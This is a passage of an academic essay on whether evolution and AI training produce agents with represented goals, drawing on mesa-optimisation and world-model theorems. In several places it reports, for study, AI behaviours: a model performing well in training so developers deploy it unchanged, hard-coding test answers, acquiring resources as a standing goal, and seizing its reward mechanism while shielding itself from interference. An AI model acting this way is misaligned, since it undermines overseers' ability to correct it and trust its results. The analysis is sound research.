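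Some made-up numbers show why this works. Ignoring air resistance and the fielder's height, suppose that a ball leaves the bat at 15 metres per second forward and 20 metres per second upward, and that gravity slows its rise by 10 metres per second each second. It lands 60 metres away after four seconds. The tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder:

| Seconds after the hit | Fielder standing at 50 m | Fielder standing at 60 m | Fielder standing at 70 m |
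|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For the fielder at 60 metres, who is in the right place, the tangent rises by a third every second. It rises faster and faster for the fielder who is too close and needs to run back, and more and more slowly for the one who is too far away and needs to run forward. None of them has to know the ball's speed or where it will land.

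The steps would also be equal for other speeds and flight times. If the ball flies for T seconds with forward speed v, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then after t seconds its height is ½gt(T − t) and its distance from the landing point is v(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance cancels T − t and leaves gt/2v, which grows at a constant rate.

A heuristic like this can replace a lot of prediction, and selection could favour it over a more demanding world model. But it applies only once the fielder is chasing the ball. The angle of gaze doesn't help the fielder decide whether to leave the catch to a closer teammate. An animal that chases only one kind of thing could have a fixed trigger for the chase, but a fielder who chases some balls and leaves others, depending on the state of the game, may well represent what the catch would achieve. Heuristics can even make represented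 goals less demanding to use, because an animal that has chosen an outcome doesn't have to plan every step toward it.

### Carrying out adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness (roughly, success in leaving descendants). Past selection favoured certain mechanisms for their effects on fitness, and those mechanisms now run whether or not they still have those effects. People who use contraception still want sex, although it won't give them children. Stuart's starved slugs stopped eating after an injection, although they needed food and had algae in front of them, not eggs.

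A good reason not to expect an animal to represent fitness as a goal is that fitness depends on events across a whole lifetime and beyond, so the animal could hardly check whether a particular action had increased it. By contrast, an animal can detect water and food within minutes, and finding them usually helps it to survive and reproduce.

Animals may still represent some goals. A mechanism that represents water and plans a route to it can itself be an adaptation, and an animal that uses it is carrying out an adaptation just as a slug does when it stops eating. Spurrett says that organisms generally don't need to represent nearer goals such as calories and hydration, but allows that some may represent some of them. Tooby and Cosmides's point therefore limits which goals selection is likely to produce, but leaves open how often it produces them.

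### Minds that depend on particular bodies

Barton and Barrett argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) that an animal's ways of sensing and moving are part of its cognition, so selection should produce different kinds of cognition in animals with different bodies. They reject the view, common among researchers who compare animal minds, that cognition is a separate stage that works on representations between sensing and moving. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, for example, and a severed arm goes on making complex exploratory movements.

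In one experiment, three species of primates watched sleight-of-hand tricks. How well the animals predicted the outcome depended on how far their species can oppose its thumbs. If prediction were independent of the body, there would be no obvious reason to expect this.

Barton and Barrett's most striking example is a test for infants. In the usual version, a baby finds a toy several times in one place, watches someone hide it in a second place, and then reaches for the first place again. Psychologists have often taken this error to show that the baby lacks a stable concept of the hidden object. But a baby who fails can pass if researchers attach weights to its arms during part of the test or have it stand instead of sit. Barton and Barrett conclude that the ability belongs to the whole baby and not to a concept in its brain. Alternatively, the baby may represent where the toy is but have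 formed a habit of reaching for the first place, which the weights may disrupt.

Their other objection is about evidence. New Caledonian crows select tools they will need later, but researchers still disagree about whether the crows represent their future needs, because other explanations also fit the results. Barton and Barrett add that an absent stimulus can influence an animal's behaviour even if the animal does not represent it. This matters because a represented goal has to exist while the outcome is absent.

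However, Barton and Barrett think that learning by association can produce flexible, goal-directed behaviour, so they are not defending fixed reflexes. They deny only that a separate, abstract faculty is needed to explain this behaviour. A represented goal also doesn't have to be separate from the body. Spurrett draws on the neuroscientist Paul Cisek's proposal that the brain prepares several possible actions at once, and that these compete while perception is still going on. Barton and Barrett also cite Cisek's work with approval. If values can influence this competition from within the movement circuits, an expected outcome might do so too.

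### When an outcome loses its worth or a route closes

Fixed mechanisms and represented goals can produce the same behaviour in familiar conditions, so a test to tell them apart has to change the conditions. One way is to make an outcome worthless, but a change in behaviour afterwards doesn't by itself show that the animal represents a goal. A full sea slug, for example, avoids food it would have attacked when hungry. Its behaviour changes with the worth of the food, but its level of hunger and the food in front of it are enough to explain the change.

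A better test keeps the animal hungry but doesn't let it see or smell the food. Suppose a rat has learned to turn left at a fork for grain and right for seeds. Researchers let it eat grain somewhere else, make it ill afterwards, and return it to the fork with neither food there. Turning left has never made the rat ill, so if it has only a fixed response or a stored value for turning left, it should go left as often as before. If it represents grain as the result of turning left, it can turn right on the first run.

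Researchers can also block a familiar route. If someone had closed a door on Herbert's way back, its rules for retracing its path would not have led it round by another door. It could only have wandered until it reached a place where one of its rules applied. A robot with a map like Toto's could register the closed door and take the next shortest route. An animal's first choice after the change is the most informative, because with enough attempts it could find a detour by trial and error. A smell from the food could also lead it there without any map.

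Failure is harder to interpret than success. A rat that keeps running to the closed door may have no represented goal, it may have one but not know another route, or it may be able to plan but still take the old route out of habit.

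## Whether the argument carries over from evolution to the training of AI

Brains use energy, and an animal that stops to plan may get eaten. Neural networks have different limits, so training might favour represented goals under different conditions than evolution did. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential argument that training on varied and demanding tasks tends to produce planners.

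*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A training program is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that lower the loss. If the finished network also searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the best, it is a second optimiser, or mesa-optimiser. Engineers choose the training objective, but the network's own objective is whatever happened to produce good results during training.

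Not every mesa-optimiser has a represented goal in the sense used above. A network that searched for the most natural-sounding sentence would be a mesa-optimiser even if it didn't represent any effects the sentence might have. A mesa-optimiser does have a represented goal when it searches among actions and scores them by their predicted outcomes.

### Which tasks and training methods favour search

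A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program doesn't need search. Chess and Go branch so widely that most games soon reach a position that is new to the program. In 2019 the best programs for these games combined heuristics learned by a network with a search procedure written by engineers. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network without built-in search would have to learn something like search to play chess well. A search only has to find a good move for the current position, while training has to find heuristics that work in every position.

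A general procedure can also be shorter than the behaviour it produces. A network trained on a single very long maze could store every turn, or it could store a method for finding a path through any maze. If the maze is long enough, the general method takes less space, and a training process biased toward simple solutions might find it from that one maze alone. Schulz's argument that one rule can replace a long list of reflexes is similar. Both arguments apply only when there is a pattern to exploit, so a network that has to classify random noise gains nothing from compression.

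Hubinger and colleagues think predicting people may have a similar effect. People plan, so a network that predicts them may need machinery for working out what a planner would do, and it could reuse that machinery to plan for itself.

Whether training produces a planner also depends on the type of model and how it is trained. A table that learns each answer separately cannot become a planner, whatever the task. A larger network can hold more kinds of procedure, including search. A bias toward short descriptions favours search, but a penalty on running time discourages it, because retrieving a stored answer is faster than searching for one. Developers who wanted to avoid learned planners could build many narrow systems instead of one general one.

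### Dividing the work between training and search

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the effect of variety with a toy model. They measure in bits the work of finding a good policy, where each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration. Ten bits narrow 1,024 policies to one.

Suppose a network will face N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training can supply P bits in total. It uses f(x) of them to build a search procedure that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up, and it divides the rest among the N situations as tuning. The best amount of search is the x that maximises

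(P − f(x))/N + x,

as long as f(x) is no more than P. The tuning has to cover all N situations, but the search can work entirely on the current one, so x isn't divided by N.

To put invented numbers on this, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x², so that each further bit of search is harder to build than the last:

| Kinds of situation (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning for each situation | Total with search | Total without search |
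|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With N kinds of situation, more search is worth building as long as the next bit of it takes fewer than N bits of training. Search adds almost nothing when there are 20 kinds of situation, but when there are 200, it is best to put all the training into the search procedure, which doubles the bits available in each situation.

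However, a search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place. Suppose that the first 500 bits used for search bring no benefit. A network facing 100 kinds of situation would then do best without search, since tuning alone gives it 10 bits and the best design with search gives it 7.5. With 200 kinds, search would still do better, giving about 7.1 bits compared with 5 from tuning alone.

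Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions. The most important is probably that no two situations share a policy. A thousand simple mazes may all have different layouts, but if a robot can get through every one by following the wall, N is really 1. So varied tasks favour search only if no simple heuristic covers most of them. The fielder who catches balls by watching an angle shows that one heuristic can cover many different cases.

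### The case for represented goals

The toy model is about search in general. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues more directly that trained policies may develop goals. It says a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

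Their example is PlaNet, a reinforcement learning agent from 2018 with three learned parts, which estimate the current state of the world, predict how actions would change it, and predict the reward in each state. At every step, PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and adds up the predicted rewards. Engineers programmed the planning, but training determined what the reward predictor responds to. PlaNet represents goals only if the reward predictor responds to outcomes in the world rather than an incidental feature of the images.

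A single network with no built-in planner could learn to plan implicitly. Ngo and colleagues leave open how far existing networks did this and claim only that it will become much more common. Planning often makes good use of limited data, and it helps with tasks where early steps have consequences much later. They therefore expect developers to choose designs that can plan, and training to push those designs toward representing goals.

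Ngo and colleagues also expect the goals an AI learns to apply well beyond the situations in its training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model (a network that predicts and produces text), to follow instructions in English, and it followed instructions in French too. Ngo and colleagues take this to suggest that it had learned a representation of obedience that worked across languages. A goal with fewer restrictions may also be simpler to represent, as "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English".

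The French example is stronger evidence of general knowledge than of represented goals. It suggests that InstructGPT represented the requested task in a way that didn't depend on the language. But the model could have produced the requested text without predicting what effects the text would have.

### Room, small steps and variety

Selection limits the size of brains because neurons use energy. Engineers usually fix a network's size before training, and an ordinary network does the same number of calculations whatever its weights are, so a planning circuit uses no extra energy. But it takes up connections that the network could have used for something else, so planning has to improve results more than those other uses would.

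Planners also have an advantage in evolution that they lack in training. Genes specify how a brain develops rather than each of its connections. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this bottleneck favours compact, general procedures such as search. Gradient descent sets every weight directly, so a network can store a huge number of specific heuristics.

Evolution and AI training both have to reach a planner through a series of improvements. A world model may bring no benefit until something uses it to choose actions, and training may settle on heuristics that already work. But developers can train a network in stages, first training a language model to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about the world, and then using reinforcement learning to change how it acts. Much of the world model may be in place before reinforcement learning begins, which would make the remaining step to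 planning smaller. Natural selection can also reuse a part that evolved for another purpose, but it can't prepare a part in advance for later use.

Training can cover far more kinds of task than any animal's ancestors faced, which raises N in the toy model. Developers also use enormous amounts of training, which raises P. With P at 10,000 and N at 100, the best amount of search is still 5 bits, but tuning now supplies 97.5 bits. A network could therefore contain a planner and still rely mostly on heuristics.

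### Time to work things out

A rat that has seen a hawk has little time to plan. A neural network can also take only a limited number of steps in a row, because information usually passes through its layers once for each output. A search ten moves deep may need more steps than the network has layers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think the limit is even tighter than the number of layers suggests. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which long chains of if-then reasoning would be hard to implement.

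Memory loosens the limit because, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a network that can save intermediate results has more time to complete a search. Their example is a recurrent network, which passes some of its internal activity from one step to the next.

By the argument about memory, written reasoning should also make planning easier to learn. A language model takes what it has already written as input for each new piece of text, so it can write down a goal, list several options and compare them over thousands of steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that reasoning protocols are central to many recent advances. If developers penalise long reasoning, though, they bring back the pressure toward ready-made answers.

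A system that reasons in writing can also represent its goal in the text. Ngo and colleagues mention AutoGPT, a program that let users turn a chat model into a system that represents goals, forms plans and acts, all in text. A written goal can serve as the represented goal of the whole system if it helps determine which action the system takes. Writing the goal down isn't enough, because a system could write a plan and then act on a heuristic instead.

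### Goals that arrive in words

A rat's body gives it a small set of needs, and Sterelny thinks a drive for each is usually enough, without explicitly represented goals. People give AI systems a much wider range of goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents as systems that can independently pursue a wide range of goals and tasks with limited external control. Their definition doesn't require human-like mental states, so it leaves open whether such an agent represents what it pursues.

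Engineers can train a goal-conditioned policy, which is a system that takes its goal as one of its inputs. Storing a separate response for every pair of goal and situation soon becomes impractical, as it does for an animal with many needs, and a user can always ask for something new. A system can avoid this problem by using the same knowledge for every goal. Several theorems formalize a version of this argument. The argument is the strongest reason to expect training to produce more represented goals than evolution does, because in training the goals themselves vary as well as the world.

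Language models also learn about goals from human text. A model that represents what a story's characters want can better predict the next line. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Jacob Andreas as evidence that language models represent the goals of the people they imitate. A language model has concepts of money, revenge and approval before reinforcement learning begins, whereas a rat's ancestors had to evolve any concept of a goal without text to learn from.

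A system can represent someone else's goal without having that goal itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that a system can model agents scientifically without being an agent. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would explain its data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and describe ways to stop agency from emerging in it. Their proposal conflicts with the idea that machinery for predicting planners will turn into machinery for planning.

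Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, now leans toward the same view of prediction. He thinks that training purely on prediction should produce a predictor rather than an agent, and that this has stayed true as models have grown. In his view, a small amount of reinforcement learning mostly brings out one of the characters, or personas, that the model learned to imitate. A persona can have goals. If a model imitating a determined salesperson chooses its words by working out what will close the sale, it is using a represented goal, though it may lose that goal when it switches to another persona.

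### Reward as a shaper of networks

Even if training produces a represented goal, the goal need not be reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one. If such an agent had been rewarded in training for eating pizza, it would choose the reward over the pizza. Turner argues that reinforcement learning generally won't produce agents like this.

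In the methods he has in mind, reward is a number used to calculate changes to the network's weights. If an agent turns toward the smell of pizza and reward follows, training strengthens whatever in the network produced the turn. In this respect reward resembles reproductive success, which shaped the rat without becoming its goal.

Turner originally added that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so other aims would have time to form first. He has since dropped this point for language models, because they learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already reasons about how to get reward, training can strengthen that reasoning when it leads to good results. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce them spontaneously. He also warns against treating every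 exploited loophole as evidence of a reward optimiser. A model that writes the expected answers into a program to pass its tests has found an unintended way to do the task, but doesn't necessarily care about reward.

His claim covers only model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the reward that follows its actions. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. PlaNet, for example, chooses actions by the reward it predicts for them. The claim's restriction to model-free methods will matter more if designs like PlaNet become common. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, expects powerful future AI to consist of reinforcement learning agents that are in many ways more like MuZero,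 a game-playing program that plans with a learned model, than like language models.

Bengio and colleagues cite a result that an agent gets the most reward by taking control of the reward mechanism and protecting itself from interference, where this is feasible. The result describes the best possible strategy, which training may not find. A policy-gradient method strengthens behavior the network has tried, so a network that never tampers with its reward is not trained to do so. A system that plans with an accurate model of its own reward mechanism could find the strategy without having tried it.

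### Whether goals are separate parts

Belrose and Pope go further than Turner and deny that AI systems have underlying goals at all. They are responding to counting arguments, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) also sets out. According to these arguments, a superintelligent AI could end up with any of a vast number of goals, and few of them are compatible with human survival, so we should expect a dangerous goal unless we have a strong reason to expect a safe one.

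Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that networks can't generalise, because the great majority of functions that fit a set of examples fail on other examples. Yet a network that learned from 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit additions could solve others. Critics answered in comments on the essay that simple functions correspond to more settings of the weights, so a proper count, of settings rather than functions, predicts generalisation. They still think most of the goals a network could easily learn would differ from the ones people want.

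Belrose and Pope's own view, goal reductionism, bears more directly on represented goals. They think a trained network has many heuristics that activate in different contexts, and that it may or may not be useful to describe the resulting behaviour as a goal. They allow that this description will fit some AI systems well, but they reject the idea of a "goal slot" whose contents anyone could change while the rest of the system went on to pursue the new goal. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that such flexibility is inefficient, because the system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case it becomes relevant to another, whereas a network that does one job can do it better by specialising.

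This is a good argument about networks that always have the same goal. It applies much less to a system that gets a different goal from each user, because such a system regularly needs the information that a single-goal network could discard.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a system's inner objective may reveal little about its behavior. They imagine a hospital planning program in which a language model proposes many plans, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the program picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Given enough proposals, the program might choose a plan in which staff constantly clean the operating room and never operate. It would be exploiting the classifier's errors, but nobody would expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers to avoid lawsuits.

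The example shows that a score with a grand label can be a crude value signal, not that the score is irrelevant. If engineers replaced the classifier with one that estimated the risk of infection, the same language model would go on proposing plans and the program would choose different ones. That is close to the flexibility that makes a goal explicit. The program lacks a good prediction of what each plan would lead to, which a system with a better world model could supply.

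Their other argument draws on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. In the frog's usual surroundings both aims produce the same snaps, so selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following Alex Rosenberg, conclude instead that the frog has no perfectly definite aim. They may be right, but an inner state with vague content can still guide behaviour. Whether a rat's goal is water or any drinkable liquid, the rat can use it to choose a route on its map.

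### Goals handed over and goals of its own

Millidge's point about specialisation and the argument from instructions are compatible if we distinguish two kinds of goal. A handed-over goal comes from an instruction and lapses when the task ends or the instruction changes. A standing goal persists across tasks and influences what a system does regardless of its instructions. Training on many different instructions creates strong pressure to represent handed-over goals. It doesn't create the same pressure for standing goals, which would often interfere with the task. For example, an assistant with a standing goal of promoting chess would lose reward whenever it brought up chess to a user who had asked about something else.

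Training could still produce standing goals. Ngo and colleagues point out that many tasks require resources, so training may keep strengthening a tendency to acquire them. At first this gives a system only a value signal for getting resources, as secondary reinforcement does in animals. Acquiring resources becomes a standing goal when the system represents having them as an outcome and plans to reach that outcome, including on tasks that don't need resources.

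A system that follows instructions could have obedience as a standing goal, or it could have a mechanism that adopts each new instruction as its goal without representing obedience as an outcome. The two systems would behave alike on ordinary tasks but might differ if something prevented the next instruction from arriving. The first system would have a reason to find out what the instruction was, while the second would have no goal until one arrived.

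Hubinger thinks the main pressure toward standing goals comes from training on long tasks, such as running a company. He thinks influencing the world over long periods requires a coherent agent that pursues long-term goals, so enough reinforcement learning on such tasks would probably create one. In late 2025 he wrote that developers had not yet done much of this training but were clearly moving toward it. His example was Vending-Bench, which tests whether a model can run a business profitably. Developers used it only for evaluation, but training on a task like it would reward gathering resources and influence.

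Long tasks require a system to keep a goal for a long time, but that goal can still come from someone else. A company's owners, for example, could set a system's goal and replace it years later. Training would more clearly favour a goal of the system's own if the same outcome brought reward in task after task, or if the system kept its memory between tasks and its instructions left most choices open.

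Once a standing goal exists, training may not remove it. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that has a long-term goal and understands how its developers train it. Such a system would have a reason to do well in training, since good results make developers more likely to deploy it and less likely to change it. Its good behaviour would then earn reward, which would strengthen the goal behind it. This argument applies only if the system already has the goal, can plan for the long term and understands its training.

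## What success at many different goals proves about an agent's insides

Representing goals would be convenient for a system that gets a different goal from each user, but it may not be necessary. Several researchers have tried to prove that any agent that is good at enough different goals must have a certain inner structure, whether evolution or training produced it. The best-known proof, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), shows that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of what its actions lead to.

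### Goals made of smaller goals

Their theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, such as the squares of a board. The agent always sees which state it is in. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.

The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to choose the alternative that is more likely to work.

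The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that can also base its actions on everything that has happened so far. Its failure rate, δ, limits the fraction by which it can fall short of the best possible policy on any goal up to some depth n. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's design or training, or about whether its preferences are consistent.

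### What the agent's bets reveal

Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with probability 0.7, and that a researcher who doesn't know this number wants to learn it from the agent. The researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. Either way, it presses a button and then tries the lever 10 times. If it presses the blue button, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it presses the red button, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. After pressing a button, the agent can only keep trying the lever, so its choice of button is a bet on whether the door will open more than k times.

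| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Blue |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Blue |

The researcher starts with k at 0 and raises it by one each time. A perfect agent presses the red button until k reaches 7 and then switches to blue. Dividing 7 by the 10 tries gives an estimate of 0.7. The agent's first action shows which way it is betting, so the researcher doesn't have to watch it use the lever.

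The estimate usually won't be exact. A perfect agent would also switch at 7 if the probability were anywhere between about 0.65 and 0.74, and narrowing that range takes more tries. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 would still have to switch at 7. If it pressed blue when k was 6, it would have only 54% of the best possible chance (0.35 out of 0.65), but it needs at least 80%. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8.

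By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the researcher can recover the probabilities for the whole environment. The researcher uses only the agent's choices, so the information must have been in the agent's policy. The proof only requires the agent to be good at bets of this kind, not at every goal up to depth n.

### How accurate the model has to be

Let p be the true probability of some outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered estimate is at most

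√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a perfect agent and a probability of 0.7, the formula limits the error to about 0.22 at depth 10 and 0.065 at depth 100. Ten tries at the lever make a goal of depth 21, because each try has two sub-goals (going back to press the lever, and getting the right result) and the button adds one more. At that depth the limit is about 0.145, which is looser than the range from 0.65 to 0.74 because the formula has to cover all probabilities and failure rates.

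Depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 1,000 has about the same limit on its model's error as a perfect agent at depth 100. So even an unreliable agent needs an accurate model if it can achieve very long goals at all.

The model may still leave out rare events. Suppose a hawk attacks a rat on either 1 in 100 or 1 in 20 of the rat's trips across a field. The chance of 10 trips without an attack is about 90% in the first case and 60% in the second. A perfect agent would bet on no attacks in both cases, so its bets on 10 trips wouldn't distinguish the two attack rates, although the difference could matter a great deal to the rat.

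Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent took between 500 and 10,000 random steps, learned a model from them, then planned with it. The recovery method used only the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, its average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

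Longer goals helped much more when the agents had more experience. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 more than halved the error for agents with 10,000 steps of experience, from 0.066 to 0.031. For agents with 500 steps, the error only fell from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the method can't recover what an agent never learned. All of these agents had a built-in model, so the experiment is a good test of the recovery method but gives no evidence that an agent without a built-in model would develop one.

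### Goals that end at the next step

An agent doesn't need a world model if all its goals are for the next step. If going left reaches water with probability 0.7 and going right with probability 0.4, the agent only has to know that left is better. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind put no limits on what any single probability could be. Their proof uses an extreme case in which all the actions available in a state have the same effects, so every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities are.

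Value signals of the kind Spurrett describes would be enough for such an agent, since it only has to rank its actions. An agent whose goals take several steps needs more than these signals.

The variety and length of an agent's goals therefore matter, which the environmental complexity thesis doesn't emphasise. The environment in the theorem can be very plain. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple navigation tasks could explain abilities that other researchers attribute to uncertain food supplies or complicated social lives, if animals had to succeed at those tasks without practice, perhaps because failure could kill them. The theorem does imply that an animal good at so many tasks would need the information, but its ancestors may never have had to be that good. An animal that gets by on one drive for each of a few needs doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

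### Random choices and simpler goals

The original proof covers only agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

If the agent can choose at random, its failure rate has to be below one half for its choices to reveal anything. Otherwise it could toss a coin before each bet, which would give it a 50% chance of success, and that is always at least half of the best possible chance. Allowing random choice also makes the estimate less precise. For a perfect agent and 100 tries at the lever, the limit on the error is about 0.069, compared with 0.046 in the original theorem.

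Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't choose at random. The goal "at most 7 openings in 10 tries" combines 968 alternatives, one for each sequence of results that satisfies it. A researcher can instead ask the agent to bet on either several openings in a row or a single failure. If the probability of an opening is 0.7, three openings in a row have a chance of 0.34 and one failure has a chance of 0.30, so a perfect agent bets on the openings. Four in a row have a chance of only 0.24, so the agent then bets on the failure. These two choices put the probability of an opening between about 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than the bets on 10 tries gave.

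This partly answers the objection that the theorem depends on very special goals. The agent no longer has to handle a huge range of complicated goals, but the goals are still bets about how often something will happen. Animals and most users of AI seldom have goals like that.

### What an agent has to remember

Oddly, Cifuentes's result for hidden states applies even to an agent that gets the same observation everywhere. Such an agent would still have to know how likely the lever was to open the door. Because there is no deadline, it needs skill only for its first choice. After that, it can move at random until it happens to reach the lever often enough, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The result definitely fails if the goals are about what the agent observes instead of the true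 state, because an agent that always observes the same thing could then perform perfectly without knowing anything about its environment.

Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* avoids some of this oddness. It assumes that a researcher can reset the environment and recreate roughly the same history many times. Under that assumption, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals must have a model that predicts its observations.

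*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent does well on average, and proves that it needs a certain kind of memory. Suppose a rat has seen water on either the left or the right and then comes to a fork that looks the same in both cases. Going left leads to water with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The rat has to bet on whether going left will lead to water. If its memory is the same in both cases, it has to bet the same way in both, so it wins half its bets, averaged over the two cases. A rat that remembers where the water was can win 90%. An agent that does well must therefore be in different inner states after histories that call for different confident bets.

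Nayebi applies the same reasoning to hidden regimes, which are conditions that the agent can't see directly and that reverse the right answer to the same question. To do well, an agent has to keep track of these regimes. Nayebi compares the resulting inner states to bodily and emotional states that influence behaviour across many tasks. This is the closest any of these results comes to motivation, but a drive such as thirst could influence behaviour in the same way without a represented goal.

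It is also unclear how much these bets have to do with acting. In Nayebi's version with hidden states, the agent only reports its bet, and the environment then runs a fixed series of actions. This is close to a test of prediction, so it isn't very surprising that an agent must predict well to pass.

### When the world changes and the goal stays the same

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) covers an agent whose measure of success stays fixed while its environment changes. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* explains the intuition. The agent's success depends on certain conditions, which in turn depend on others. If the agent keeps doing well when any of them changes, it must have learned how they affect one another.

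Suppose a rat usually finds green plants next to water. If it knows only that the two go together, it will do well until someone interferes with one of them. Cutting down the plants leaves the water where it was, and putting a plastic fern in a dry corner doesn't create water there. To cope with both changes, the rat has to know that the water keeps the plants alive, not the other way round.

An agent that can pursue any goal in an unchanging environment doesn't need all of this knowledge, as Richens and colleagues point out. It has to know how likely each action is to lead to each combination of plants and water. Those probabilities can be the same whether the water affects the plants or the plants affect the water, so the agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is true. Coping with new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In 2025, Ceriscioli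 and Mohan extended the causal theorem to problems with a sequence of decisions, according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026).

The causal theorem gives good support to the idea that variable conditions can force an agent to learn how the world works. It gives less support to the idea that they can force an agent to represent goals. The agent's measure of success never changes, so it doesn't need a separate state that could represent different outcomes at different times.

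### One goal and a plain table

An agent with a single fixed goal in an unchanging environment can act perfectly without anything like a full model of it. It needs only a table that gives one action for each state.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who knows nothing about the environment and then learns which policy is optimal for a given reward. With n states and m actions, the observer gains n log m bits of information about the environment. This is because in almost every environment, each state has a single best action, so the observer learns which of the m actions is best in each of the n states.

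For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. Describing that environment fully could take 1,900 probabilities, 19 for each of the 100 combinations of state and action, because the probability of the twentieth possible next state follows from the others. Those 46 bits are some information about the environment, but far too little to predict what every action would do. The paper's informal explainer, *how much information does an optimal policy contain about*, acknowledges that this is far from showing that the information has the structure of a world model.

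Evolution or training could build a table like this by trial and error. If a pool never moves and a rat only wants water, the rat's success gives no reason to think it has anything more than the table.

### Containing a model without planning with it

A table can also cover many goals if it has a separate set of entries for each. Suppose someone filled in a vast table with the right first action for every bet about the lever. The researcher could recover the probability of 0.7 from it, just as from an agent that planned. The table would contain a world model in the sense that it held this information, but it would never predict anything.

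Richens and colleagues accept this limit, saying their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model but not what the agent uses it for. They still conclude that an agent can't be trained to generalise to long tasks without learning a world model. That is a fair conclusion about how much an agent has to learn, but it doesn't refute Brooks's view that an agent can act well without consulting a central model first.

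The theorem from Richens and colleagues is still much stronger than the "good regulator" theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. People often cite the 1970 theorem as proof that anything that controls a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller always does the same thing in the same state. A controller that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition. Recovering accurate probabilities from an agent's bets is much better evidence that the agent has learned something about its environment.

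### Where the goal comes from

In the original theorem, the agent receives its goal as an input whenever it chooses an action, so it never has to form or remember one. The theorem therefore does not establish whether an agent would also develop standing goals.

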